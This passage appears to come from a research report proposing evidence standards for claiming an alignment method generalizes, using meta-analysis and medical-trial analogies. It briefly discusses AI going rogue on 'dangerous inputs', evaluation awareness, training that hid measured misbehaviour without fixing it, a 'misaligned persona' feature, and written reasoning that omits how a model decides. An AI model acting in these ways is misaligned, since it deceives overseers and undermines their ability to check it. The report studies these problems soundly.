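The standard below is original to this report. It combines these medical rules with the statistical results on heterogeneity, dependence and selective reporting, and sets the minimum evidence for each of the four claims.

| Claim | Benchmarks | Statistics to report | Controls | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It helped on these benchmarks | One or more, with every result reported | Each effect and its full standard error | Equally tuned baseline in the same test setup; check for leaked questions | Three training runs, or more for small effects |
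| 2. It helps on average over similar tasks | Ten, from at least five unrelated families | Random-effects average, its confidence interval and τ | Those for claim 1, and a benchmark list fixed in advance | Four base models |
| 3. It helps on most similar tasks | 15, or 30 if the effects seem to vary little; a third of them held-out | Prediction interval, share of tasks harmed and number of clear gains | Those for claim 2, and a method frozen before the held-out tests | Four base models, and a second research group |
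| 4. It helps in a named, different domain | Three from that domain, with realistic length and tools | Effect in that domain alone, then combined with other evidence | Those for claim 1, and a check for evaluation awareness | Monitoring in use, with a stated point at which to withdraw the method |

These numbers are partly conventions, but there are reasons for them. If the effects varied as much as in the six-benchmark example, going from six benchmarks to ten would narrow the confidence interval for the average from ±4.4 points to ±3.0, which would be enough to establish an average gain of 4 points on that base model. Fifteen is the smallest number of benchmarks for which Mátrai and colleagues would present a prediction interval. If 12 of 15 benchmarks show clear gains, a simple count is enough to rule out that the method fails on half of similar tasks. Four base models is roughly the minimum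 for estimating how much the effect varies between models.

Claim 4 doesn't require the evidence for claims 2 and 3. The hospital engineer who wants to summarize patients' notes can skip the 15 general benchmarks and test on notes. If the hospital will use one particular fine-tuned model, the engineer doesn't need repeated training runs either. One carefully built test may be enough for a single job. A claim about medical work in general needs several tests, so that a quirk of one scoring program can't produce the whole result.

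The European guideline strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough in adolescents and adults. In the same way, developers could include a few tasks from likely target domains in their main evaluation from the start, to learn early whether the method behaves differently there.

Few papers would meet the standard for claim 3, and a university group may be unable to afford three training runs on each of four base models. The group can still publish a gain on its benchmarks, which is claim 1, and leave the broader claims to later work. Preregistration would strengthen the evidence for any of the first three claims.

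### How much risk is acceptable

The right standard also depends on what happens if the method fails. Let p be the chance that it does harm on a new task, G the gain if it helps and L the loss if it harms. Using the method is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or

L/G < (1 − p)/p

The six-benchmark results gave a 20% chance of harm, so expected gains and losses cancel out when the loss is four times the gain. The table shows this break-even ratio for other values of p, the chance of harm, along with the number of consecutive successes needed to show with 95% confidence that the share of tasks harmed is at most p.

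| Chance of harm | Largest acceptable loss, as a multiple of the gain | Unbroken successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.7 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 8% | 11.5 | 36 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

When τ was uncertain, the six benchmarks were consistent with values from 8% to 37%. A user who wants to be safe against that uncertainty should accept a loss of at most 1.7 times the gain.

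The risk looks less serious if the value of gains and the harm of losses are proportional to points. With the same t-distribution as before, tasks that benefit gain 5.8 points on average and tasks that get worse lose 3.5. The method would then break even only if each lost point did about seven times as much harm as a gained point did good. For a writing assistant, the ratio of harm to good would easily stay below that level.

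More evidence is needed when a failure would be severe. Suppose a training method would be worth $100,000 to a company if it makes an agent more reliable, but would cost $10 million if it backfires and the agent deletes customer records. The loss is 100 times the gain, so the company should use the method only if the chance of harm is below about 1%. At 20%, the expected loss is $2 million, against an expected gain of $80,000. Showing that the chance is below 1% by counting successes alone would take 299 independent benchmarks, which nobody is likely to run.

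Reducing the loss may be easier than reducing the probability of harm. If backups and human approval for deletions cut the cost of a failure to $300,000, the loss is only three times the gain, and a 20% chance of harm becomes acceptable.

This calculation compares using the method with not using it, which is the wrong comparison if a developer would deploy the agent only because of the method. In that case, the method can also fail by helping too little. If an agent needs a 4-point improvement to be safe enough to deploy, the six-benchmark results imply a 50% chance that the method will improve it by less than that, even though the chance of harm is only 20%. For safety decisions, the developer should usually calculate the chance of falling short of the required improvement.

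### When to test in the target domain

A perfect test in the target domain would keep the company from using a method that fails or rejecting one that works. Without the test, the company would use the method in the example with backups and face a 20% chance of losing $300,000, so the test would save it $60,000 on average. Without the test, the company would reject the method in the $10 million example and miss an 80% chance of gaining $100,000, so the test would be worth $80,000 on average. The company should be willing to pay up to these amounts for the test.

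An imperfect test is worth less, and its errors matter more as the stakes rise. Suppose the test always passes helpful methods but also passes some harmful ones. In the $10 million example, the test must catch more than 96% of harmful methods for a pass to justify using one. A test that catches 98% is worth $40,000, and one that catches 90% is worth nothing, because the company should reject the method even if it passes.

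A direct test of ordinary performance doesn't need to be very large. When a company combines adult and children's data, the European guideline suggests expressing the borrowed information as an effective sample size, which can also be done here. If a fifth of the answers change between the original and the trained model, the result of a test with n questions has a variance of about 2,000/n in squared percentage points. The six-benchmark prediction for a new task has a variance of 18.3. The six benchmarks therefore provide about as much information about a new task as 109 questions from that task, even on the favorable assumption that the new task is exchangeable with them.

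A 500-question test in the target domain would therefore get more than four times the weight of the six benchmarks. Under a normal approximation, if the test showed a gain of 1 point, the combined evidence would still leave about a 20% chance of harm. A gain of 4.3 points would reduce that chance to about 1%. An engineer who can write 500 realistic questions about patients' notes will usually learn more from testing on them than from reading results on another dozen general benchmarks.

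Some targets can't be tested directly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". A realistic test would have to give the AI that opportunity, so a failed test could itself be the disaster. Developers can test in safer situations that increasingly resemble the dangerous ones, and transportability analysis can identify the assumptions needed to apply those results to the dangerous ones. But the last step, from safe to dangerous situations, remains an extrapolation. Because a wrong prediction could be disastrous, it makes more sense to keep the AI out of such situations than to rely on a narrow prediction interval.

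### Are broad averages good enough for engineering?

Engineers can reasonably object that the standard takes too long to meet. They need a fix that works now, and they rarely need to know a method's effect in every setting. If the fix fails somewhere, public benchmarks let them quickly measure the failure and try again.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that try to fix one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and tries to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, argues that this work is relatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

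The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures they targeted. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse. According to Anthropic's account of the project, each failure typically had three to five benchmarks, and the team excluded methods that damaged general ability.

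The results are good evidence that benchmarks can guide useful engineering, because the team checked the methods on tests that the agents never saw during development instead of relying on the average of the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. Without those checks, the gains could have resembled those from Anthropic's test-like training, which lowered measured misbehaviour without improving the audit results.

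Each of the ten failures got its own method, so the successes show that the automated search works, but not that any one method works on all ten. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and they limit their conclusion to well-characterized failures like these.

The engineers are right about low-stakes, reversible decisions. A team that can undo a bad update the same afternoon has a small L and may need only claim 1 and a quick trial. The engineers' argument doesn't apply to failures that nobody can undo.

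### Do hand-picked benchmarks make the intervals meaningless?

A statistician might make the opposite objection, that the standard relies too much on meta-analysis. The benchmarks are not a random sample from a known population of tasks, and the effects may not follow a normal distribution. Reporting a prediction interval to one decimal place, such as −7.0 to 15.0 points, therefore overstates its precision, and readers may mistake it for a measured fact.

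Deeks and colleagues give this objection some support. They open their chapter on meta-analysis with a section titled "Do not start here!", where they warn that the results can be very misleading if reviewers haven't first considered how they framed the question, chose the studies and checked for bias. They also say that most Cochrane reviews include too few studies to investigate reliably why results vary between studies.

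One reply is that some of the calculations don't need a population of tasks. Deeks and colleagues note that a common-effect average can be interpreted without assuming that every study has the same effect. Under that interpretation, the average summarizes only the included studies. A laboratory can likewise report a weighted average as a summary of its own benchmarks, as long as it doesn't present the average as a forecast.

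A claim about new tasks depends on assumptions whether or not it includes an interval. A researcher who writes "the method generalizes" after gains on eight of ten benchmarks is predicting results on other tasks, usually with more confidence than an interval would express. Including the interval makes the prediction explicit enough for readers to criticize.

Reviewers can also use prediction intervals to reject broad claims with more confidence than to accept them, because developers may have chosen favorable benchmarks. An interval that extends well below zero even on favorable benchmarks casts doubt on the claim that the method reliably helps, but a narrow, entirely positive interval could result from the choice of benchmarks. Reviewers can still reject a claim wrongly, since intervals from few benchmarks can be too wide by chance, and a group looking for failures may have picked unusually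 hard tests.

The objection holds against precise-looking numbers from four or five benchmarks. It is also decisive when we know the target differs from the tests, so claim 4 requires direct evidence instead of an interval.

### Should understanding the mechanism count for more?

Some researchers would put less weight on the number of tests and more on knowing why a method works. The pembrolizumab approval supports this view, since results from four patients with a given cancer could not have justified it without an understanding of the biology. In alignment, Li and colleagues' cheese experiment offers similar support, because the two models' shared cheese preferences did not reveal the different values behind them.

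In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) makes a related case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team wants to understand this well enough to anticipate how training will affect alignment. Testing a model from the outside may also be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may leave out more of how it reaches its answers.

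OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave widely, provides an example of evidence about mechanism. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In GPT-4o they found a feature that they associate with a "misaligned persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the feature affects behaviour.

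If an alignment method worked by suppressing such a feature, developers could check whether the feature also stayed suppressed in the target domain, without waiting for a rare disaster. The European guideline calls the medical equivalent a bridging biomarker, and requires evidence that the biomarker correlates with the outcome in both adults and children. Developers would likewise need some evidence that the feature predicts misbehaviour in both the tests and the target domain.

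The main reply is that researchers don't yet understand models well enough for this to replace testing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to practical problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey's team has also shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's post makes a strong case that developers need to understand generalization, but it doesn't show that they have an explanation that predicts where a method will work.

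Plausible mechanisms also fail often. Guyatt and colleagues cite the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the covid-19 pandemic, which rested on indirect evidence. The BRAF approval excludes colorectal cancer because similar drugs had worked poorly in patients with that cancer, although the mutation alone gave reason to expect them to work.

Evidence about mechanism is more decisive against transfer than for it. The omicron laboratory tests were enough to turn the panel against the antibody drugs, because a drug that can't attach to its target is very unlikely to work. But for a method to transfer, every important link in the mechanism must hold in the new setting, including links nobody has thought of. If researchers found that an alignment method acts only through a feature that is inactive during long agentic tasks, developers should stop relying on the method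 for those tasks, whatever its benchmark scores.

An explanation of why a method works should count in favour of transfer only if it has made risky predictions that came true. Researchers should use it to predict which new tasks the method will help with and which it will fail on, then test both. Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they tested their explanation by adding irrelevant details to the training environments. Several such successes could justify a smaller test in the target domain, as strong similarity between adults and children does for children's medicines. Some testing there should still be required while the possible loss is large.
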